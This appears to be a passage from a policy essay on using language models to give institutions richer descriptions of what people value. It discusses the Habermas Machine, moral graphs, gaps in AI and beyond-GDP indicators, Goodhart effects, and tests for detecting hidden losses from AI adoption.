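Until recently, only people could write and interpret thick descriptions, so large institutions relied on thin ones. Kommers and colleagues think a hospital system or a social network could represent meaning well if it employed enough anthropologists, historians and literary critics. They propose that language models do part of this work alongside human experts.

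The most concrete suggestion from Kommers and colleagues builds on qualitative coding, a social science method. A researcher who studies anger on social media might write a paragraph of instructions describing how people's punctuation changes when they are enraged, then use it to score each post from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). A trained student can do the scoring, but an expert normally has to write new instructions for every study. Kommers and colleagues want a model to write the instructions for any subject and then apply them, while professional coders check a sample.

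This method reduces text to a number between 0 and 3, which again loses detail. A manager who learns only that anger averaged 1.4 this month knows little about what people are angry about. The gain therefore depends on whether the institution keeps the original text and consults it.

Kommers and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Context is more than a list of facts such as someone's country, language and ethnicity. One gesture can have several correct interpretations, as a thumbs-up does in different countries, so a system should keep them all. It also needs both the insider's view, such as a gambler's talk of "hitting it big", and the outsider's, such as an AI researcher's talk of "sparse rewards". Nobody has a good way to get from what an experience means to how much it matters. Meaning also changes, partly through how people tell their stories. In one set of experiments, people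 rated the same events as more or less meaningful depending on the story that framed them, so a model that retells people's lives could change the meaning it is supposed to record.

Theirs is a position paper, and it does not test whether a model can do any of this reliably.

### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, doubt that free text is enough. Full-stack alignment means bringing AI systems and the institutions around them into line with what people value, at every level from the single user to the market. They argue that information about those values currently gets lost as it moves up these levels. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, the platform records daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

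They criticise two common ways of representing what people want. The first, a ranking of preferences, leaves out people's reasons. If a woman puts her career ahead of her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. The second, plain text, lets people answer in slogans, whose meaning can be unclear. Someone who writes "Abolish the Police" may be signalling loyalty to a political side or summarising a considered view about safety and public spending.

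Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which set rules for what can count as a value without deciding which values are right, much as grammar constrains sentences without deciding what people say. Klingefjord and others developed a method in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked what they would consider when choosing a reply. Some people first preferred an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but after reflecting decided that they cared about whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another. A program combined these judgements into a "moral graph" that shows which values the group considers wisest in a given situation. In a representative sample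 of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

This is encouraging for such a divisive subject. But people can consider a process fair even if it misses something they care about, and the filter that removes slogans could also remove real demands, since someone who writes "Abolish the Police" may mean it literally. Pandey and Saxena found that official documents had no place for demands not to use a system at all. An interviewer that keeps looking for the deeper value behind such a demand might record a concern for children's safety and leave out the demand itself.

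Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Their remedy is a better standard, whereas Kommers and colleagues want institutions to standardise less.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind test a five-step system that looks for common ground in text people write in their own words. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can reach agreement through reasoned discussion under ideal conditions.

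1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and returns the top drafts for the group to rank themselves.
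5. The participants criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select new versions.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups each had a member trained to act as mediator and promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants still preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative than the mediators' statements, but detected no difference in how fairly they summarised the group's opinions. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms skilled ones.

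The groups also became less divided. The difference between the percentages of people who agreed and disagreed with a proposal grew by about eight points on average after the discussion, but it didn't grow in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and got similar results. They found some evidence that people moved in the same direction on five of nine questions, but nobody seemed to change their position on Brexit.

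Noema's essay objects that the system's designers built it to produce these outcomes and then used the outcomes to measure its success. The criticism is fair for the endorsement figures, since Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise endorsement. It applies less to the fall in division, which was not a training target. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, points out that the study didn't measure whether participants came to understand or respect one another, so clever wording might have created an illusion of agreement. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, as summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, suggest that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as how it ranks statements.

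*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a further objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want discussion to aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record what a group still disagrees about, and that people may endorse it for that reason.

### Do models flatten unusual views?

Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions, using software to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the round of criticism, probably because the minority had objected to the first version.

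The results are less reassuring for larger collections of opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on a collection of 3,000 opinions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Ordinary language models' ratings of the summaries had only a limited correlation with people's, so a city that summarises opinions with one model can't just use a second one to check whether the summary is fair. A smaller model trained on human judgements did better, which suggests that developers can reduce this problem.

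Using AI to imitate residents instead of asking them appears riskier. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang and Morgenstern, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. It found that models asked to stand in for members of a group can misrepresent the group and make its members seem more alike than they are.

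In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-written statements meant to please a very large group may be short and bland, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions contains invented ones. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground first at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

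This would make checking easier, but it could also lose views held by small, scattered groups. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 residents use wheelchairs and want lower kerbs, and that a view passes each stage only if at least three of the ten people or groups support it. If the city seats residents at random, only about one table in 100 will have three wheelchair users. At the next stage, that table will be the only one of ten to support the request, so the request will be dropped. A city could avoid this by keeping a separate list of minority requests, but it would then have to accept that common ground doesn't cover everything residents need.

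Language models may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, as Tessler and colleagues note. In the Habermas Machine, this is like miscounting a vote, because the predictions decide which statements people see. The researchers suggest letting people see and correct the predictions, but that takes more of residents' already scarce time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

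### A city that reads its tenants' interviews

Suppose a city asks 1,000 of its tenants each year to rate its repairs service from 1 to 5. On one estate, everybody gives a 4. On another, three-quarters give a 5 and a quarter give a 1, so the average is also 4. The city could see the difference in the individual scores, but it still wouldn't know why some tenants were unhappy.

The city replaces the score with ten-minute interviews, which a language model reads and summarises. According to the summary, tenants on the second estate find the repair crews quick and polite and like them, but the crews often paint over damp, which comes back by spring. The old survey had no question about damp. An official can now read the interviews behind this finding and search next year's to see whether the problem has improved. The city also learns about a man who would have given a 4 on the old survey because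 he has never had a dry bedroom and doesn't expect one.

The interviews have weaknesses too. If 140 tenants mention damp, the other 860 may have dry walls or may have talked about something else. To find out how common damp is, the city still has to ask everyone the same question. A new version of the model may also interpret the same words differently, so an apparent improvement could be due to the upgrade. Running the new model on the old interviews would help show whether it was.

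Suppose that the city ties the repairs department's budget to the share of interviews that the model summarises as "problem solved". Damp comes back in 300 of the 1,000 homes by spring. The city has been interviewing tenants then, when all 300 complain, so the department scores 70 percent. The department moves the interviews to the week after each repair, when the paint is fresh and only 50 tenants have noticed anything wrong. Its score rises to 95 percent, even though the homes are no drier.

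The model has summarised every interview correctly, so a more capable model would report the same 95 percent. Staff could also coach tenants, or discover by trial and error that the model counts "sorted for now" as solved. The department could use its own language model to test thousands of opening questions and find the one that gets the most cheerful answers. The city would learn more by choosing the dates and questions itself, and by sending an inspector with a damp meter to 50 randomly chosen homes in spring.

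One of Edelman and colleagues' proposals has the same problem. They imagine AI "market intermediaries" that bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much their products improve customers' lives. A gym, for example, would be paid for its members' lasting vitality instead of for memberships. That is a better goal than selling subscriptions to people who never come, but it would also give the gym a reason to influence the intermediary's assessment, perhaps by recruiting people who were already healthy. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their open research questions.

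### How data systems change what they record

The city's repairs department changed its behaviour to suit the model. Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argue in the Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024) that this is already happening throughout the economy. A New York restaurant has named itself Thai Food Near Me to match what people type into a search box. Songwriters put catchy choruses near the beginning of songs to exploit Spotify's algorithms. Podcasters deliberately mispronounce words because listeners post corrections, which count as engagement. Ghost kitchens cook only for delivery, so the restaurant a customer sees online may not exist anywhere else.

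Raghavan and Schneier also think that AI changes who reads the records. Scott's officials made records and used them. Now one program can create a picture of the world and another can act on it, even if the official responsible can't read it. In the city, a director might see only that 95 percent of problems were solved, and not know that anyone had moved the interviews.

Raghavan and Schneier's examples are anecdotes, and some of the changes, such as a restaurant's silly name, are harmless. But the examples show that people will reshape what they make to suit a data system without being ordered to, as French householders did when they built with fewer windows. Raghavan and Schneier go further and claim that better algorithms can't rescue rigid systems, because the thinking behind such systems is mistaken. Their examples don't establish that, and both writers accept that modern institutions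 were largely an improvement on what came before.

They also hope AI could help people deal with large institutions in ordinary language. Early tools already simplify tedious paperwork. In the housing example, a tenant could use such a tool to find out what repairs the city owes her, without telling the city anything more about her life.

### What if the state can read everything?

She has good reason to be careful about what she tells the city. If she describes the damp honestly, she might mention that her brother sleeps in the spare room, which her lease forbids. A housing office could use the interview to fix the wall or to evict her, and a tax office might be interested in any rent her brother pays.

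Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could be dangerous if it succeeds. A state that could interpret huge amounts of personal writing would no longer need the spies and informants whom George Orwell imagined hunting for "thoughtcrime". More accurate models would increase this danger, just as the thoroughness of Amsterdam's population registers made them useful to the occupiers.

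The city could remove names, delete recordings and legally bar other departments from using the interviews. These protections matter for accuracy too. If tenants don't trust them, they will leave out the brother, and perhaps the spare room and its damp wall, and the summary would then include only what tenants are willing to tell their landlord.

People may also distort their answers to get what they want. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes participants are sincere, and that repeat users may learn to manipulate the result. They ask whether participants would still act in good faith if a real political decision depended on the outcome. Researchers could test ways of detecting insincere answers, but a system that treats unusual opinions as suspicious could silence the people it was meant to find.

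### What people know but can't write

Interviews may never capture some useful knowledge. Part of what Scott calls *mētis*, or practical know-how, is unwritten only because nobody has asked about it. The rule about oak leaves and maize fits in a sentence, and a model could collect thousands like it. But a harbour pilot could give an interviewer his best explanation of how he brings a freighter in, and someone who memorised it still couldn't dock the ship.

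Better AI might learn some of this from video and sensors instead of words. But if a port stopped training pilots once it had the recordings, it would still lose the practice through which people discover that the sandbars have moved.

Text can at least preserve a vague warning. OpenAI's testers were uneasy about GPT-4o, and a five-point scale would have turned that unease into a 3 or a 4. But the company had their remarks in words and still released the model.

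### Who has to act on the answers?

Better models should resolve some of these objections. Developers can train them to understand more dialects, keep minority views in a summary and link each claim to the interviews behind it. The models may also pick up more practical knowledge. But interpreting interviews better will not determine who chooses the questions, who may use the answers against the people who gave them, or whether anyone has to respond.

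Kommers and colleagues recognise that powerful institutions might not use richer information for good, but reply that political solutions need the technology first. That may be true of a city with a million unread interviews, but any official in Allegheny County could have understood the families' objection about poverty without a language model. The families had no power to make the county answer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly criticises plans to use AI for public deliberation because they tend to ignore the organised groups that compete for power in real politics.

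Tessler and colleagues begin their follow-up with a case in which people did get an answer. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys ranked patients by their time on the waiting list and the years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and to those in urgent need. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, the system adopted a new algorithm that weighs ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. A language model could have read the comments much faster, but experts, patients and advocates would still have had to decide how to weigh an older patient's claim against a younger one's.

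## What do current AI indicators leave out, and how could a hidden loss be detected?

The people who rewrote the kidney rules had a list of ten factors and could argue about each one. Nobody has agreed on such a list for AI as a whole. Investors, journalists and governments judge AI by the figures available, and most of these measure how capable it is or how much people use it.

### What the usual figures count

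A capability index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. A task time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR, is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can be left unsupervised for four hours.

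AI companies report their revenue and the share of their new code that AI writes. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and economists compare employment in jobs that AI can and can't do. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies what people do with Claude. Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly collection of figures on research, test scores, investment, laws and public opinion. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers what AI can do and what risks it poses.

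| Figure | What it counts | What good it stands for | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Scores on a set of tests | Ability to do useful work | Work with no agreed score |
| Task time horizon | Length of task that AI completes half the time | Ability to work alone | Reliability, and whether the task was worth doing |
| AI company revenue | What customers pay | Value to customers | Free use, and harm to people who aren't customers |
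| Firm adoption surveys | Firms that say they use AI | Spread of the benefits | Whether it helped, and whether staff had a choice |
| Share of code written by AI | Code that AI produced | Productivity | Whether the software is better, and who understands it |
| Employment in exposed jobs | People with a job | Livelihoods | Skill, discretion and meaning at work |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Uses and outputs of Claude | Economic benefit | People who don't use Claude, and what happens after a conversation |
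| Stanford's AI Index | Figures from many sources | The general state of AI | Most of what its sources omit |
| International AI Safety Report | Published evidence on capabilities and risks | Safety | Regular figures for most harms |

Several of these indicators would look the same whether people were gaining or losing from AI. A firm that makes its staff use a tool they find useless counts as an adopter, just like a firm whose staff love the tool.

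The International AI Safety Report comes closest to covering these goods because it discusses risks to human autonomy, including the loss of skills. But it reviews separate studies of different people, so readers can't tell from it whether people have more or less control over their lives than they had a year ago.

### A closer look at the Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic's index is unusually detailed. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) introduced five basic measures: the skills involved, the difficulty of the task, how much freedom users give Claude, Claude's success, and whether the purpose is work, study or personal. Anthropic produces these measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) also classified what people got from their conversations. It found some output in 93 percent of conversations, most often an explanation (17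 percent) or a document or report (15 percent).

The index estimates how valuable work is by matching each task with the occupation that normally does it and looking up the wage. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, so their tasks count as more valuable. The comparison covers only work conversations, so it leaves out a daughter who asks Claude how to lift her father out of bed without hurting him.

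The index also rates Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, but not the user's. The typical chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the typical session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, produces one from a single human prompt. The writer who gives that single prompt may have gained autonomy by saving an hour on a post she didn't care about, or lost it because she stopped deciding what she thinks.

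The index's measure of success has a similar limit. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that people who have used Claude for longer are more likely to get a successful response. They have become better at using Claude, but the index has no data on whether they have become better or worse at doing the same work without it.

One finding in the June edition counts against the fear of a hidden loss. Anthropic surveyed users and matched about 9,700 of them to their actual use of Claude. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work, and felt that their skills were growing in value. If delegation were making their work worse, we might have expected some of them to say so.

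The survey is weaker evidence about people in general. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Anthropic reasonably excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the study period to reduce random error, but this removes most of the people who tried Claude and gave up, who are the most likely to have noticed a problem. People who were already optimistic may also delegate more.

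Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* describes possible economies in 2030 in terms of growth, wages, jobs and unemployment. In its fastest scenarios, society becomes far wealthier while knowledge workers' wages and job prospects get worse, and the remaining challenge is to share the gains. A society that shared its gains perfectly would look like a success in this model even if its people had lost all say over its AI-run institutions.

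### How far has official work beyond GDP come?

At the request of member states, the UN Secretary-General appointed a group of economists and statisticians, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, to propose a broader set of figures. The group's report, *Counting What Counts* (May 2026), recommends a dashboard of 31 indicators to be used alongside gross domestic product. Close to half come from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals.

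The dashboard includes several things that older statistics ignored, such as time spent on unpaid care, loneliness, trust in other people and satisfaction with life. It also includes environmental assets. The group warns that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone would be "myopic". In remarks that appear in the Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026), António Guterres, the Secretary-General, similarly asked for metrics that match people's actual goals instead of proxies that hide problems.

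None of the 31 indicators covers autonomy or influence over decisions. The closest are the share of people with confidence in the civil services and the share satisfied with their last experience of a public service. An AI-run benefits office that paid everyone promptly and ignored every objection to its rules could score well on both.

The group's *Interim Progress Report* (2025) lists two better indicators among the examples under discussion, "agency" and "ability to participate in societal decisions and activities". The final report gives no reason for leaving them out, but it says that many of the people consulted warned against politically sensitive or methodologically contested indicators, and that the group preferred figures that many countries already produce. Measures of influence would have been hard to justify on both grounds, partly because a government that gives its citizens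 little influence has reason to object to a figure that would show it.

Even the goods on the dashboard will be hard to track. GDP comes out every quarter, but several of the group's indicators lag by two to four years. Only 18 percent of countries have data on satisfaction with public services, and the 46 percent that have data on unpaid care collect it about once every five years. A city could adopt an AI system and replace it twice before the first relevant figure arrived.

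The group also failed to agree on a single headline number. One option would adjust average household income up or down according to how a country's inequality compares with the global median. Another would add penalties for poor results in areas such as health and the environment. The group would fix the inequality median at its base-year value, and any other benchmark should be fixed the same way. If the benchmark for loneliness were each year's median and people everywhere became lonelier, the benchmark would rise too, and the typical country would receive no penalty. The formula would then miss the loss, as a survey does when the people answering it have lowered their expectations.

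The interim report proposed a version of GDP that accounts for goods such as locks and barbed wire, which have no value in themselves but let people enjoy other things safely. A similar adjustment could improve AI revenue figures. If one company pays for AI that writes spam and another pays for AI that filters it, both payments count as revenue, though people's inboxes are no better as a result.

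Countries have slowly begun to use such figures. According to the United Nations (2026), Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators and Britain tracks 59 well-being indicators of its own. Talks among governments resumed in November 2026 under Spain and Malaysia and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Governments still disagree about whether to have a headline number.

The expert group wants its indicators to influence national budgets and international finance, and hopes that comparing countries will give them incentives to improve. This would turn the indicators into targets. The group sensibly asks universities and civil society to keep up their own analyses where governments may have a conflict of interest. But it also wants governments to take over surveys of loneliness and life satisfaction that now come mainly from Gallup, a private polling company. That would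 make the data less dependent on one firm, but each government would then be running a survey used to judge its own performance.

### A claim that fits every result

The belief that unmeasured goods are eroding gets no support from measured figures if it fits both a rise and a fall in them. Suppose health, trust and life satisfaction all rise in a country that adopts AI quickly. Someone who holds this belief can answer that the theory predicts good figures. If the figures fall, the same person can say the hidden damage has started to show in them.

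A rule from probability theory makes this precise. When a result comes in, the odds that there is a loss change as follows:

odds after = odds before × *P*(result if there is a loss) / *P*(result if there is no loss)

If good figures are 90 percent likely whether or not anything is being lost, seeing them doesn't change the odds of a loss. A test is useful only if the probabilities of its results differ between the two cases. Suppose a test would find a gap 60 percent of the time if the loss were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Finding a gap would triple the odds of a loss. The test would find no gap 40 percent of the time with a loss and 80 percent of the time without one, so that result would halve the odds. If three independent tests of this kind all found no gap, even odds would fall to 1 to 8.

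To be testable, a claim of hidden loss has to say what will be lost, who will lose it, by when and roughly how much. For example, someone might claim, "Within three years of getting an AI tutor, pupils in this district will solve fewer unfamiliar problems by themselves than pupils in similar districts, even if they enjoy lessons more." If the pupils do just as well, the claim was wrong. Its author may then suspect a loss of curiosity, but that is a new claim and needs its own test.

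People who think nothing is wrong should also say beforehand which abilities or freedoms matter to them. Otherwise they can dismiss every bad result as the loss of something unimportant, and no result could count against their view.

The heaviest users' optimism in Anthropic's survey should count as some evidence against a hidden loss, since a critic would surely have cited the survey if those users had been miserable. The critic could argue that these users have undergone value capture and now want only what Claude gives them, but that possibility isn't enough to dismiss their answers.

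A claim that AI indicators miss some loss can be a reason to search for one, even if the claim doesn't specify what is being lost. A household can likewise buy a smoke alarm without knowing where a fire will start. But the decision to search isn't evidence that anything has been lost.

### What each side should expect to find

The two views do make different predictions, at least where someone can collect the data.

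| What to observe | If people are losing something | If they are not | What else could explain a worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures that nobody is rewarded for improving | Fall behind, or fall outright, while targeted measures rise | Rise too, perhaps more slowly | The measures cover different things |
| People who are free to leave | Leave or refuse, especially after they gain experience | Stay, or come back after a break | Price, fashion or a better rival |
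| Performance without AI | Drops further than among people who never used it | Holds steady or improves | Temporary disruption when the AI goes off |

American schools provide an example of the first comparison. In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools according to their scores on a new state test. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, found that fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, enough to move an average pupil ahead of roughly 77 percent of the earlier group. On a national test that brought schools no reward, reading scores hardly changed. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what the tests covered, but a gain in reading that large should have shown up on both.

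The national scores were flat, however. Kentucky's pupils had probably gained much less than the state test suggested, but the scores don't show that they had lost anything. With AI too, if a measure with stakes attached rises by ten points and one without rises by three, people are better off on both, though the gain may be exaggerated. A fall in the second measure is much stronger evidence of a loss than a slower rise.

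Departures are harder to interpret, because people may stay with something they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students about TikTok. On average, the students wanted about \$59 to give up their accounts for a while if everyone else kept theirs, but they would have paid about \$28 for everyone, themselves included, to give it up. A company whose users felt this way could truthfully report that hardly anyone leaves. A mass departure is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but a low departure rate is little evidence that all is well when people lose out by leaving on their own.

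When a comparison shows that people's performance without AI has dropped, someone still has to judge how much the lost skill matters. Some skills, like running a telephone exchange by hand, are no great loss. A drop matters more for doctors, or for anyone who has to check the AI's work.

### Keeping a measure out of incentives

If no official, company or AI system gains from a figure, nobody has a reason to manipulate it. A government could pay an outside institute to survey the clients of an AI-run benefits office and ensure that the results don't affect the office's budget or the training of its software. This is good at catching inflated results on official targets, as the national test did in Kentucky. However, it requires a second survey on top of the official one, and it can't detect a loss that neither survey measures.

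The main difficulty with the survey comes when it finds a bad result. If officials ignore the result, the survey was a waste of money. If they respond by cutting the office's budget, the survey becomes a target, and the staff will prepare for it the next year.

Machine-learning researchers know this problem from their test sets, the examples they keep out of training to check how well a system works. If a developer has 20 equally good versions of a model, and random error gives their test scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3.7 points too high. Using the test to choose a version causes this error, an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, even if nobody cheats. The same could happen to OpenAI's newer checks for flattery if the company tries many versions of a model and releases the one that passes.

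So the objection is right that acting on a held-out measure gradually makes it unreliable, but officials can slow the decay. They could let a bad survey result trigger an inspection, give no bonus for a good one, and base any penalty on what the inspectors find. Staff would still have some reason to influence the survey, if only to avoid an inspection, so someone would eventually have to pay for a new measure.

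### Rotating the measures

An auditor can also keep a stock of measures and choose one at random after the work is finished. Suppose a department will lose \$100,000 if it does badly on its yearly check, and can fake a good result on any one check for \$20,000. If the department knows which check is coming, it gains \$80,000 by faking. If the auditor will draw one of ten, faking a single check still costs \$20,000 but saves only \$10,000 on average, so the department loses money by doing it. A real improvement that costs \$80,000 and raises all ten results is now the better investment.

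In general, if a bad result costs the department *L* and faking one check costs *g*, faking stops paying once the number of possible checks, *k*, is greater than

*L* / *g*

In the example, that means more than five checks. But AI could make faking much cheaper. If a language model can produce convincing paperwork for \$500 a check, the auditor needs more than 200 checks, and it may be hard to think of 200 that are worth having. The money would then be better spent on checks that are expensive to fake, such as visits to damp bedrooms, than on a longer list.

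Another drawback of rotation is that a city asking about damp one year and rudeness the next can't tell whether either is getting worse. The national school test largely avoids this problem. Each pupil answers only a small part of the full set of questions and no school gets its own score, so teachers have little reason to prepare for the test and the full set can be reused every year.

Rotation cannot detect a loss that every measure in the stock misses. If none of the 200 checks tests whether clients could refuse a decision, the auditor will not find out by changing the order of the checks.

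### Long interviews with a few people

Open conversations are better for finding a good that nobody thought to list. An agency could choose 60 people at random, talk to each for two hours, and have senior officials read all the transcripts. It wouldn't need to cover a whole city or use a language model to do the reading. If each interview takes one working day to arrange, conduct and write up, all 60 would take 60 working days of staff time.

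If a problem affects a share *p* of the population, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen people has it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 60 interviews, the chance of interviewing at least one affected person is about 95 percent for a problem that affects one person in 20, but only 45 percent for one that affects one in 100. Raising the second figure to 95 percent takes about 300 interviews. The interviews detect the problem only if an affected person also mentions it.

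Many people won't mention a hidden loss in an interview because they don't know about it. A villager, for example, could not have described what spruce was doing to the soil. A company that interviews only its current users will also miss those who left, so it should interview some people from old customer lists and some who refused the product.

Interviews can also suggest losses that aren't there. At the usual 5 percent standard, a researcher who compares 20 topics between two years should expect about one to look significantly worse by chance. Interviews are best for identifying possible losses, which a separate survey of new people can test.

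### Switching the system off for a while

The most direct test is to do without the AI and compare people's abilities and wishes with what they were before they used it. This differs from a rehearsal that tests whether people could take over an institution.

A test for hidden skill loss needs a comparison group. Suppose caseworkers correctly decided 80 out of 100 test cases before their office adopted AI, and 74 a year later with the AI off. If scores also fell from 80 to 77 in offices that never had AI, perhaps because the law became more complicated, only three of the six additional errors are plausibly due to the AI. Randomly choosing which offices adopt AI, and when, would make that conclusion much firmer.

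A trial shutdown like this can reveal both lost skill and staff preferences. If staff ask to have the system back, that is evidence in its favour, but if they ask to keep it off, the adoption figures were misleading. During the trial, the organisation loses whatever good the AI was doing, which may be trivial for an office that writes newsletters but unacceptable for a hospital whose AI finds tumours. People who have just lost a familiar tool will also be slow at first even if they have forgotten nothing, so a two-week trial could mostly measure the disruption of losing it.

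Short trials can't detect losses that build up slowly or affect everyone at once, as losses from ranked feeds may. Detecting them would require some places to go without the system for years. If the AI turns out to be as good as its supporters hope, a town that waits would give up a lot, and it might reasonably want to be paid. German foresters had a similar comparison available in the surviving mixed woods. They could have sampled the soil there and under the spruce every ten years, starting long before the second crop began to fail.
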